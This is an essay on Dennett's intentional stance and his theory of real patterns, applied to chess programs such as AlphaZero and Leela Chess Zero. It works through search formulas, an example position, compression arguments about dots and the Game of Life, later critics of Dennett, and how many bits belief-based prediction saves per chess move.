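# The intentional stance and real patterns applied to game-playing programs

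## Game-playing programs and the three ways of predicting them

The AI laboratory DeepMind built the program AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Someone watching one of its chess games might say that it "thinks" its attack is worth a pawn. Chess players often talk this way and understand each other easily. But the remark ascribes a belief to a machine, and philosophers disagree about what makes such an ascription correct.

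*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's public account of the program, describes the kind of play that prompts the remark, in which the program is willing to give up pieces early for gains that arrive much later. The question would have been fairly easy to answer for the previous generation of chess programs. Stockfish, a leading program of that generation, scored a position by adding up features that people had written by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design and contrasts it with AlphaZero's. A programmer could open Stockfish and check whether the terms for the attack outweighed the missing pawn, but AlphaZero contains no such list of terms.

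The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose usual example was a chess computer, held that a program can be truly said to believe something even if nobody finds a belief inside it. On his view, the statement is true if ascribing the belief is part of the best way to predict what the program will do. On the rival view, a belief is something inside the program, so the statement is true only if that thing is there.

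### How the programs choose a move

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids of numbers. These record where each piece stands now and where it stood over the previous seven turns, who may still castle, and a few counters. The network then computes a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value estimate, which gives the program's expected result as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). The input doesn't record who the opponent is or how well they play.

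The tree search examines possible continuations before the program commits itself to a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the volunteers behind an open-source program of the same design, sets out the loop. Starting from the position on the board, the search follows moves down the tree of continuations until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, or the rules supply the result if the game is over there. The search then carries the value back up the path and updates a running average for every move along it. At each fork it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

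$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the move, and N_total is the number of visits to the position it is played from. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The search visits a move if its evaluations have been good so far, or if the policy favours it and it has had few visits. When the search has used all its visits, the program plays the most visited move.

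In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues show one of AlphaZero's searches at stages from a hundred simulations to a million. The search comes from a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero, playing white, examined pushing a pawn to c6 but then pushed a different pawn to d5. They write that AlphaZero "considers" the move to c6, so even the program's builders use a mental verb to describe its search. AlphaZero searches selectively, examining about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still won their main match, with 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games.

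Nobody told the network which positions to prefer. DeepMind started it with random parameters, supplied the rules, and had the program play against itself. The 2017 paper reports 44 million games of chess at 800 simulations per move. Training on those games adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this quantity:

$$(z - v)^2 \; - \; \pi \cdot \log p \; + \; \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the value estimate v and the actual result z. The second penalises the policy p for differing from π, the share of visits the search gave each move. The last keeps the parameters small. Training therefore teaches the network to predict both the result of the game and how the search will distribute its visits. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then produces better training targets for the network.

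Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers began in 2018 as an open reproduction of AlphaZero, splits the value estimate into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and also estimates how many moves remain. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019), the creator of KataGo, the equivalent program for Go, had the network also forecast the final score and the eventual owner of every point on the board. He reasoned that a loss alone doesn't show which region of the board caused it, whereas a wrong forecast of ownership shows where the mistake lies. KataGo is still being trained. Volunteers have contributed more than 106 million games to the current run, and in 2026 the project moved to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

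Some of these outputs already look rather like beliefs. A forecast that White will own the lower left corner, for example, is at least something a person could believe. A network's internal activity has no labels, so researchers read it with probes, which are small models that learn to detect a chosen property, such as king safety, from that activity. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) built probes for many chess concepts.

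### Belief and desire

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) defines it as, roughly, the attitude someone has whenever they take something to be the case. It need not involve doubt, reflection or conscious thought at the time. Most people, for example, believe that they have a head but seldom think about it. A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. A person can take other attitudes to the same proposition, such as hoping, fearing or wanting.

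Desire differs from belief in its "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so a false belief is a mistake, while an unfulfilled desire is not a mistake of that kind. Action depends on both. A chess player who believes that a rook move gives checkmate, and who wants to win, will normally make the move. A parent who has the same belief but is trying to lose to a child will play something else. An observer therefore cannot infer a single belief from a single move and has to ascribe beliefs and desires together, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

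### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts with someone who is playing against a chess computer and wants to predict its next move. He distinguishes three ways to predict it and calls each a stance.

A person who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, they could predict any move by tracing the effects of the input energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Dennett calls this labour "pointless and herculean", and says that people keep the physical stance mostly for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

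From the design stance, the predictor considers how the machine is designed to work and ignores what it is made of. Someone who knows the program can work out its reply to a move by following its instructions, provided that nothing breaks. Depending on the level of detail, the smallest parts in the description may be components that generate and test strategies, circuits that multiply and divide, or single transistors. At every level, the predictor assumes that each part does its job.

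The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, as well as working. The predictor treats the computer as a rational player and expects it to find the best move. Dennett thought that by 1971 even the people who had written the best programs could no longer predict them from the design stance. AlphaZero strengthens his case, since its designers wrote the search and the training procedure but self-play set the parameters.

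The intentional procedure runs as follows.

1. Ascribe information to the program: where the pieces stand, how they move, what has happened so far. Include misinformation if there is reason to.
2. Ascribe goals, with some weighting among them: checkmate, winning pieces, defence.
3. Work out the most rational move for a player with that information and those goals.
4. Predict that move.
5. If the program plays something worse, revise. Begin with a high estimate of its rationality and lower it where its play reveals flaws.

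Step 1 takes more care than it seems to. Dennett notes that his prediction might depend on whether the computer has information about him, for instance that he cannot see four moves ahead and has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. AlphaZero's network receives no information about its opponent. Someone who expects it to set a simple trap because its opponent is a beginner has ascribed information the program lacks and will predict badly.

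Step 3 relies on an idealisation. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) has the predictor start by assuming perfect rationality, on which a system believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and then revise downward. This starting point is awkward for chess, because the result of perfect play from any position follows from the rules and the placement of the pieces, so a perfectly rational player would already know it. No program does, and neither does the predictor. Dennett's remedy is to require only that the system be rational enough to reach the implications that matter in its current situation. In practice, the predictor supplies as much foresight as he or she can, which causes trouble when the program is the stronger player.

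Treating a machine as rational requires some reason to expect that it is. For living things, Dennett appeals to natural selection. A visitor to a strange planet could ascribe beliefs and desires to its inhabitants on the assumption that selection had fitted them to their surroundings. Self-play provides a similar reason for AlphaZero, because training pushes the network toward moves that still look good after search and toward accurate forecasts. This supports the assumption of rationality more strongly in the kinds of position that self-play produces than in others.

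### One position, predicted three ways

White has a king on g1, a rook on e1, a knight on d5, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. The program plays Black, with a king on g8, a rook on d8, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is Black's turn. The black rook can take the undefended white knight, which would level the material. But the capture would lose immediately, because once the black rook leaves the back row, White's rook can move to e8 and give checkmate, with Black's own pawns blocking the king's escape.

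To predict AlphaZero's behaviour from the physical stance, a predictor needs to know the electrical state of every relevant component in its machine, which used four specialised chips in its matches, and the physics to calculate how that state will change. Nobody could gather the data or do the calculation. If both were perfect, the prediction would almost never be wrong, and it would cover cases that the other stances miss, such as a chip failing halfway through the search.

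Predicting a move from the design stance requires knowing the search rule, the network's parameters and the number of simulations. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied, each of the 20 layers outputs 16,384 numbers, so a move that takes 800 evaluations involves about 260 million of them, not counting the steps inside each layer. The only practical way to find the exact move is to run a copy of the program, which is more like watching the move than forecasting it.

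A coarser design-stance prediction is still possible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. The policy gave the capture a probability of 0.4 and the quiet king move to f8 a probability of 0.2. The first visit to the capture may have looked fine, with the material level, but later visits reached the rook move to e8, which the rules score as −1 for Black. After nine visits the capture averages −0.8. The king move has had 24 visits and averages −0.3, since Black is still a knight behind. The formula gives the capture −0.8 + 0.4 × 10/10 = −0.4, and the king move −0.3 + 0.2 × 10/25 = −0.22. The next visit therefore goes to the king move, although the policy rated the capture twice as likely, and the prediction is that the program will not take the knight.

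That forecast fails if the hardware or the code is faulty, or if the predictor has misunderstood the design. The number of simulations matters a good deal because the search averages the evaluations below a move, so it must visit a single crushing reply several times before the average drops. Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* describes a mode with no real search, in which the program evaluates the current position once and plays the move the policy ranks highest. With the invented policy above, which ranks the capture first, a program in that mode takes the knight and gets mated.

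From the intentional stance, the predictor needs the rules, the position and the assumption that Black wants to avoid mate and win back the knight. A club player can make the prediction in a minute. Black has sixteen legal moves. Four of them, including the capture of the knight, allow mate at once, and a fifth (rook to c8) loses the rook to a knight check on e7. Four more avoid these immediate losses, but they either give up the attack on the knight or leave Black open to mate if the rook captures it. The remaining seven, the king move to f8 and the six pawn moves, give the king cover or an escape square, so that the rook threatens to take the knight safely, and a rational player picks one of these.

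The intentional stance does not identify which move the program will choose, and Dennett does not claim that it should. In 1981 he estimated that a typical chess position has perhaps half a dozen moves worth considering, and he counted it as a success when the stance narrowed the field that far. The value of that narrowing can be calculated in bits. In his own example, which closely resembles this position, a computer declines to take a knight because it "knows" that it would eventually lose a rook if it did.

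Intentional predictions can fail in more ways than design or physical predictions. The predictor may have the program's information or goals wrong, or may be too weak a player to find the best move, or there may be no single best move. The program may also have a flaw, which the intentional stance gives no warning of. Dennett observes that people first adjust the information they have ascribed, or the weighting of the goals, and only then doubt the rationality of the whole system. If the program does take the knight, the predictor would first ask whether someone had switched the search off, so that the program never detected the mate, and then whether someone had set it to lose to children. It would make sense to give up on rationality and fall back on the design stance, cataloguing the program's habits, only after a run of unexplained blunders.

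### From prediction to belief

A reader can accept all of this and still deny that the program believes anything, and in 1971 Dennett did not object to that. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he said outright that the definition does not make the beliefs real. He wrote that the predictions come out the same whether we call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". Taking the stance was a practical decision, and someone playing against the program could always refuse to take it "and accept its checkmates".

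By 1981 he was claiming much more. A system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is now "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To believe a particular proposition is to be an intentional system whose best interpretation, meaning the most predictive one, includes that belief. The predictions have to be reliable and there have to be plenty of them, so one lucky guess about one move earns nothing. Dennett also withdrew the suggestion that belief depends on who is watching. People may choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work if they took it is a fact about the system. (His later account of what kind of fact turns on compression. The 1981 definition also lets in thermostats, which he accepted and many of his critics did not.)

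Under the definition, whether AlphaZero believes that its attack is worth the pawn it sacrificed depends on a range of predictions. If it has this belief, it should pass up chances to win the pawn back when doing so would slow the attack. It should avoid exchanging queens, since that would usually end the attack, and it should stop behaving this way in similar positions where the enemy king is safe. If an interpretation that includes the belief predicts such choices better than any interpretation without it, AlphaZero has the belief and there is nothing further to discover. The sacrifice alone would not show that it has the belief, because a program that had overlooked the loss of the pawn would have made the same move.

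According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism, the view that believing something centrally involves having an internal representation with that content, one that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Dennett compares having a belief, on this view, to having a virus. Outsiders can make good guesses from the symptoms, but whether someone has it depends on what is inside them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a well-known version of representationalism in which the representations are sentences in a "language of thought".

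In his 1981 reply, Dennett separated two claims that he thought his opponents were treating as one. The first is that talk of beliefs picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he considered beyond serious doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the head produces it. He expected some loose version of the second claim to be true of people, but he took it to be a hypothesis about machinery. He also reversed the usual order of explanation, arguing that an internal state counts as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of something that already qualifies as an intentional system. He also rejected the complaint that computers choose their moves in the wrong way. Ten years after the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, he argued in MIT Technology Review (2007) that Kasparov's brain must also search and prune somehow,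 and that to credit him with "insight" is only to admit that nobody, including Kasparov, knows how he does it.

With AlphaZero, unlike Kasparov, anyone who has the network can inspect every number in it, including the value estimate. Suppose the estimate is +0.3 after the pawn sacrifice and +0.1 after the safe alternative. The program in some sense rates the sacrifice higher. But the estimate is a forecast of the result and doesn't represent an attack or a pawn. A better endgame or a trapped bishop could produce the same number. Someone who holds that the belief is an internal state has to find something more specific in the network's activity or in the search tree, and show that the choice of move depends on it.

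The two views can therefore conflict over a real program. Across thousands of games, AlphaZero might play exactly as if it weighed attacks against pawns, while no probe finds anything inside it that corresponds to the weighing. It would still count as a believer under Dennett's definition, but not under representationalism. Alternatively, a probe might accurately read the strength of an attack from the network's activity, even though the program's choices never depend on that information. A representationalist would then have some support for ascribing a belief, but not yet a state that functions as one, and Dennett would have no reason to ascribe the belief.

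## When a pattern in behaviour counts as real

By 1981 Dennett held that the success of the intentional stance is a fact about the program, independent of the observer. He still had to explain what sort of fact it is. If AlphaZero can have a belief that nobody finds inside it, something else must make the ascription true. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answered that a pattern in the behaviour makes it true, and he took his test for patterns from the mathematics of data compression. He first applied the test to printed dots, which raise no questions about minds.

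### Nine hundred dots

Dennett had a computer print six frames of 900 dots each. The program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars in each frame, but it also added noise by switching some dots to the wrong colour. The amount of noise varied between frames. One frame is almost perfect, two have 25 per cent noise, and in the worst the bars have vanished.

Sending an exact copy of a frame by giving the colour of every dot in turn takes 900 bits, whatever the frame looks like. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits for the cleanest frame. If nine dots are wrong, the list takes 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to pick out one dot from 900. Even with a generous allowance for describing the bars, the message is far shorter than 900 bits.

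At 25 per cent noise a plain list stops working, because 225 exceptions at ten bits each come to 2,250. A better code numbers every possible set of k exceptions and sends only the number of the right set. The whole message then costs

$$L + \log_2 \binom{900}{k} \;\approx\; L + 900\,H\!\left(\frac{k}{900}\right), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the bars and state k. With 225 exceptions the second term is about 730 bits, so describing the bars still saves bits if L is below about 170. With half the dots wrong the second term is about 900 bits, so describing the bars only adds to the total. The same program produced that last frame, but Dennett doubts that it makes sense to speak of a pattern there that nobody could ever discern.

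Dennett defined a real pattern by reversing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Chaitin had called a series random if no description of it is much shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing the data dot by dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Dennett requires a method of description to work for any frame that might come up. This rules out having sender and receiver agree to call the frames A to F and then transmit a single letter, because names for all the possible 900-dot frames would themselves need 900 bits. The bits needed to specify the method therefore count too. By the same standard, a theory of a chess program that has the program's games built into it hasn't compressed them.

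The last clause of the definition makes patterns independent of any particular observer. If someone rewrites the dots as a string of hexadecimal digits, the bars become almost impossible to see, though the data are the same. Chess positions from real games likewise contain order that novices miss. Dennett cites Adriaan de Groot's finding that experts recall these positions very accurately but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard.

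### Simple patterns with more errors

People who talk about what a chess program wants accept that their description won't reproduce its games exactly, and they may differ in how much error they accept. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy pattern of bars. Jones bets on the plain bars and allows for a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a much more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his bets take so little work that he can place more of them.

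Suppose Jones is wrong about a quarter of the dots. Correcting his errors takes about 0.81 bits per dot and correcting Brown's takes about 0.29, so over 900 dots Brown needs roughly 470 fewer bits for corrections. If Brown's pattern takes fewer than 470 extra bits to state, his total description is shorter. With more dots, the difference in correction bits grows while the number of bits needed to state the pattern stays the same, so Brown's total description must be shorter if the series is long enough. But Jones was boasting about how little calculating he has to do, and the number of bits in a description doesn't measure that, because a short description can take a very long time to use.

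Dennett treats the choice between the two patterns as practical, depending on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the predictor can put in. On his definition both patterns are real, since each gives a shorter description of the data than the full list does. He also thinks that two interpreters of one person's beliefs can differ in this way, with no further fact to settle which of them is right.

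### A chess player made of cells

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to get from dots to beliefs. The game has no winners or losers. It consists of a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick. Otherwise it is off. These rules are the entire physics of this world, and anyone who applies them carefully can predict every later state without error.

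Some arrangements of cells in Conway's Game of Life behave like objects. A glider is five cells that are on, and four ticks later the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal, though no cell has moved. An "eater" is an arrangement that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Someone who knows about gliders and eaters can predict what a large region will do without calculating each cell, though stray debris may drift in and make the prediction wrong. Dennett compares this kind of prediction to the design stance.

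People have also proved that gliders and eaters can serve as the parts of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about 10 trillion cells, which would need a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell.

Since the machine can run any program, it can run a chess program, and Dennett supposes that it is playing against itself. An observer who sees only cells has to follow trillions of them. One who recognises the computer can ignore the gliders and predict which symbols it will write and which state it will enter next. An observer who also realises that the symbols stand for chess moves can look for White's best move and predict that the next stream of gliders will mean "rook takes queen". Dennett calls the saving in calculation "stupendous", because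 the chess observer can make this prediction mentally instead of working out the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. But the prediction may be wrong if the program plays badly or if debris breaks the machine.

### Bits saved and computation saved

Dennett's argument about the dots does not carry over to the chess player as easily as it seems to, because he measured the saving for the dots in bits, while the huge saving in Life is mostly of another kind.

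For a machine of 10 trillion cells that runs for 300,000 ticks, listing every cell at every tick would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits. But the starting state and the rule fix everything that follows. The starting state needs at most 10¹³ bits, and the rule needs no more than 512, one for each possible arrangement of a cell and its neighbours. The physical description is therefore already about 300,000 times shorter than the full listing. The chess description can't improve on this as an exact record, because "White takes the queen" leaves nearly every cell unspecified. Knowing that the machine is a computer loaded with a certain program might help someone state the starting position more briefly, but that saving comes from the design stance. An observer who treats the machine as a chess player does, however, avoid updating 10 trillion cells 300,000 times.

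Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, discusses a theory on which the laws of nature are the algorithms in the best possible compression of all the data. If we applied that theory to the Game of Life, it would seem to yield only Conway's rule, and no laws about gliders or checkmate.

AlphaZero raises the same difficulty. Its self-play games follow from the rules of chess, the training code and the random numbers used in training. If someone had recorded all the sources of randomness, a fairly small file could regenerate the network and every game it played against itself. The file would compress the games very well, but predicting a move from it would require repeating the entire training run. If only the shortest description counted as real, AlphaZero's beliefs would be rejected in favour of a description that is impractical for prediction.

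Dennett's definition requires a pattern's description to take fewer bits than listing the data, but it doesn't have to be shorter than every other description. Whether the chess description qualifies therefore depends on what the data are. If they are the cells, the chess description doesn't reproduce them at all. If they are the moves, the question is whether ascribing beliefs and goals lets someone state the moves in fewer bits than a list would take, counting the bits needed to state the ascriptions. For a real program, that question has a numerical answer.

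It seems that Dennett could not drop description length in bits and rely on saved computation alone. Speed is evidence of a pattern only when the fast method is also shorter than what it predicts. A stored list of a million coin tosses contains no pattern, yet it saves a huge amount of computation because anyone can look up the next toss instantly instead of calculating how the coin spins.

Dennett therefore needs both the saving in bits and the saving in computation, for different purposes. If describing the program's beliefs took fewer bits than listing its moves, that would show that the description captures something in the play. If predicting moves from those beliefs takes less computation than running the program, that explains why anyone should keep talking about beliefs when the program is available and more accurate. Dennett says in a footnote that physical predictions override design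 predictions, which override intentional ones, but that the overriding predictions usually require too much computation to be practical.

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) considers a small sealed box of fluid. Describing its atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, while describing the fluid takes a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature. Physicists can derive the fluid's equations from the atoms without concluding that there is no fluid. Wallace counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict well enough to be useful. By that standard, we can't deny that AlphaZero has beliefs just because its code determines its moves, any more than we can deny that the fluid exists because it is made of atoms.

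### Mild realism and its rivals

Dennett compares a belief to a centre of gravity, a mathematical point that engineers use in calculations even though it is not a physical part of the object. He contrasts it with "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost. That point is equally well defined but useless. His mild realism, which he places among four other positions, is the claim that beliefs are good abstractions, like centres of gravity, and are as real as the patterns they describe.

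Jerry Fodor holds the strongest form of realism about beliefs. He thinks a pattern in behaviour is evidence about beliefs only if the brain contains a cleaner version of the same pattern, written in inner sentences, to which slips and accidents are added on the way out. Dennett made his first dot frames like that, by adding noise to perfect bars. But he made another set by scattering black dots loosely around five centres, which gave the bars soft edges, and then repeatedly picking a small window at random and turning all the dots in it to the majority colour. This produced fairly sharp bars, though no step had drawn any. He suspects that beliefs similarly look sharp because people report them in separate words. A chess commentator's "it thinks the attack is worth a pawn" is also more clear-cut than an average over hundreds of evaluations.

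This shows that behaviour can be orderly even if the process producing it isn't. It doesn't show which kind of process people or chess programs have, and Dennett acknowledges this by calling Fodor's view a gratuitously strong presumption rather than false.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, like Dennett, located beliefs in the pattern of behaviour. He compared rival interpretations of one person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett is less of a realist than Davidson, because he thinks two good interpretations can make different predictions.

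Richard Rorty went further and argued that the pattern is in the eye of the beholder. Dennett replies that astrologers also see an elaborate system of patterns, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. This reply seems decisive where bets can be settled, as they can on every move in chess.

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better than belief and desire that people would give those up. Dennett grants that a lower-level description will always predict more of the noise, but he doubts that it will be worth the effort. Anyone who runs AlphaZero's code with its parameters can already predict every move, yet people still say that the program wants to attack, as Dennett would have expected. Churchland could still be right, though. Someone might find a better description of the network that is both accurate and easy to use.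 Under mild realism, people would then have little reason except habit to go on talking about beliefs.

### Which patterns deserve the name

Dennett's definition is generous. Anything that beats the list gets in, and most of his critics have wanted a stricter test.

The American philosopher John Haugeland raised a different worry in "Pattern and Being" (1993), partly using chess as an example. Counting bits presupposes that somebody has settled what the elements are, whether dots, cells or chess pieces. In the online reading group *Reading for Feburary* (Streetlight, 2016), a participant sets out Haugeland's alternative, on which an object is a pattern that people hold to standards. Because a supposed object can fail to meet these standards, an observer can discover a mistake. If a bishop that began on a light square turns up on a dark one, either the observer has misread the board or somebody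 has broken the rules. Bit-counting would treat the bishop as one more exception to list, not as a sign of a mistake. For beliefs the standard is rationality, so a set of ascriptions that made no sense together wouldn't count as a set of beliefs, even a noisy one.

Dennett can accept a good deal of this. The intentional stance already requires the predictor to treat the system as rational, and interpreting the Life machine as repeatedly making illegal moves would predict badly and soon lose its appeal. But he can't derive the "ought" in "a bishop ought to stay on its colour" from compression. It is also unclear whether Haugeland provides a firmer basis. Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* treats chess as perhaps the model case of Haugeland's view and argues that the view makes our relation to the world close to a matter of convention.

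James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to keep the link between real patterns and compression but count fewer patterns as real. Suñé and Martínez explain in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Ladyman and Ross's 2007 definition has two main requirements. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports calculations about cases nobody has yet observed. It must also not be redundant, meaning that a description of the world without it would be incomplete. Ladyman and Ross measured patterns by logical depth, the number of steps needed to produce a string from its shortest program.

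Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of that shortest program, and show that it counts padded strings as patterns. They take a random string A of 600 megabytes, divided into three equal parts, and form a dataset D from two copies of A. The first part, A1, is plainly a pattern in D, because anyone who has it needs only about 400 more megabytes to rebuild D. Attaching 200 megabytes of fresh noise to A1 produces a string that is exactly as helpful as A1 and still passes the test, because no shorter string can reproduce all of D. In chess terms, the test might accept "it wants to attack the king and believes that the Moon is hollow" as well as "it wants to attack the king".

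Suñé and Martínez repair this with conditional complexity, K(D|P), the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it has P to work from. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

$$K(D \mid P, Q) = K(D \mid P) \quad \text{and} \quad K(P) < K(Q)$$

In words, Q adds nothing to what P already provides, and P is simpler. A pattern is real if it is informative about some dataset and not dispensable for it. The hollow Moon does not count as real, because the interpretation without it is shorter and just as informative. One acknowledged limit is that anybody can make a random string "real" by inventing a dataset out of two copies of it, so the data have to come from the world.

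Their repair runs into trouble with AlphaZero because it measures simplicity in bits rather than computation. Let P be the program, Q an interpretation in terms of beliefs, and D a record of self-play. Given P and its random numbers, Q adds nothing to the description of D, so the first condition holds. Q then counts as real only if it is simpler than P. The network's file is very large, but K measures the shortest recipe for it, and the training recipe is short. A long, detailed interpretation could therefore be dispensable in favour of the useless recipe described earlier. Logical depth, which measures computation, gives a more sensible answer, since a network that takes so much self-play to produce is very deep. Suñé and Martínez call Ladyman and Ross's preference for depth "relatively idiosyncratic" and note that the two measures agree on their own examples. The measures disagree on a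 trained chess program, where depth looks like the better choice.

In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), the philosopher of science Tyler Millhouse questions an earlier step, Dennett's assumption that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of the low-level data. The arithmetic for Life went wrong at the same step. Millhouse has proposed looking instead at the interpretation that connects the two levels. In the Santa Fe Institute's summary of the idea, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. The institute's example is a dead salmon whose brain scan appeared to show it considering other people's points of view.

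This fills a gap in Dennett's account of the Life machine, which says little about how complicated the code for turning cells into moves may be. With a complicated enough code, almost any flickering grid could be read as playing a brilliant game. Millhouse's related criterion for when a physical system carries out a computation also requires the interpretation to get counterfactuals right, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. A good code for the Life machine must therefore give the correct reply to moves that never occurred in the game.

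AlphaZero's moves need hardly any decoding, so the interpretive work is in inferring beliefs from them. When a move seems to contradict the claim that AlphaZero values the attack, an interpreter can always keep the claim by adding another belief, such as that the queen was trapped or that the endgame would go badly. Each added belief makes the interpretation longer and, on Millhouse's view, less likely to describe anything real.

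Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, has since objected that Life is a poor model for science in general. Gliders show up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually accept an object once several independent kinds of evidence agree on it, as they accepted atoms when different methods gave the same count. A belief that appeared only in a program's choice of moves would, like a glider, have a weaker claim to be real than one that also appeared in the program's value estimates or in how it distributed its search.

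The most sweeping objection is that no test of this sort can work. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that any dataset is the sum of any pattern and a suitable remainder, so the barred frame is also a frame of polka dots with many corrections. That alone needn't worry Dennett, since the corrections would normally add more to the description than the polka dots saved. But McAllister adds that the saving depends on the noise, which has nothing to do with the pattern. By changing the other causes, someone could produce data that a bogus pattern compresses better than the real one does. He concludes that all patterns are equally real. Dennett had planned to contribute replies to the book containing McAllister's chapter but died before he could, as Millhouse, one of its editors, recalls in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science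 and Nature* (2026).

Suppose AlphaZero favours attacks, but every opponent in the record swaps queens by move ten. Citing the attacking preference will then barely shorten a description of the games, and some accident of those opponents' openings may shorten it more. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads beliefs off one fixed set of games. It matters less if beliefs are patterns in what a system is disposed to do, which is how Wallace reads Dennett, because the relevant data then include what the program would play in positions that its opponents never allowed. Those data are mostly out of reach for a person, but anyone can set up such a position in an open program like Leela Chess Zero and see what it plays.

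## How many bits belief talk saves on chess moves

To compare a description in terms of beliefs with a plain list of moves, we need to know how far the beliefs narrow the choice. Dennett gave a figure in a footnote replying to a critic who had objected that people are interesting because they are unpredictable. He answered that chess is interesting for the same reason, since the intentional stance "can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves". Although he offered this as a concession, eliminating that many moves is a large saving in bits.

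### From ninety percent to bits

Suppose a player has 35 legal moves. Someone who knows only the rules can number the moves and send the number of the one played, which takes log₂(35) = 5.13 bits. The fraction makes sense as an average, because a good code packs many moves together. More generally, a move to which the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so expected moves take fewer bits than surprising ones.

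Ruling out 90 per cent of the moves leaves 3.5 candidates on average. If they always include the move played, and the predictor treats them as equally likely, encoding each move takes log₂(3.5) = 1.81 bits. That saves 3.32 bits a move.

No real predictor is always right, though, and a code that gives the excluded moves no probability at all can't record one when somebody plays it. So suppose the candidates include the move nine times in ten. The predictor spreads a probability of 0.9 over the 3.5 candidates and 0.1 over the other 31.5 moves. A candidate then costs −log₂(0.9/3.5) = 1.96 bits, and any other move costs −log₂(0.1/31.5) = 8.30 bits. The average is

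$$0.9 \times 1.96 + 0.1 \times 8.30 = 2.59 \text{ bits}$$

which saves 2.54 bits a move. Compared with the plain count, each candidate has become nine times as likely and every other move a ninth as likely. A correct forecast therefore saves log₂(9) = 3.17 bits, and a wrong one loses the same amount. A predictor who is this confident but right only half the time saves nothing.

The saving also depends on which of Dennett's estimates we use. If the stance narrows the choice to his half a dozen reasonable moves and is again right nine times in ten, specifying the move takes 3.28 bits, a saving of 1.85. In the position with the undefended knight, Black had sixteen legal moves and a rational player would choose one of seven, so the stance saved only log₂(16/7) = 1.19 bits even if it was certain to be right.

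### Codes that chess websites use

Chess websites store enormous numbers of games, so their programmers have a practical reason to store each move in few bits. The simplest method uses only the rules and numbers the legal moves in each position. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that this takes about 5.11 bits a move on a sample of human games. The match with 5.13 is partly a coincidence, because the method rounds up to a whole number of bits in every position, and 35 moves would need six. The sampled positions must usually have had fewer than 35 legal moves, and a code without the rounding would use somewhat fewer bits.

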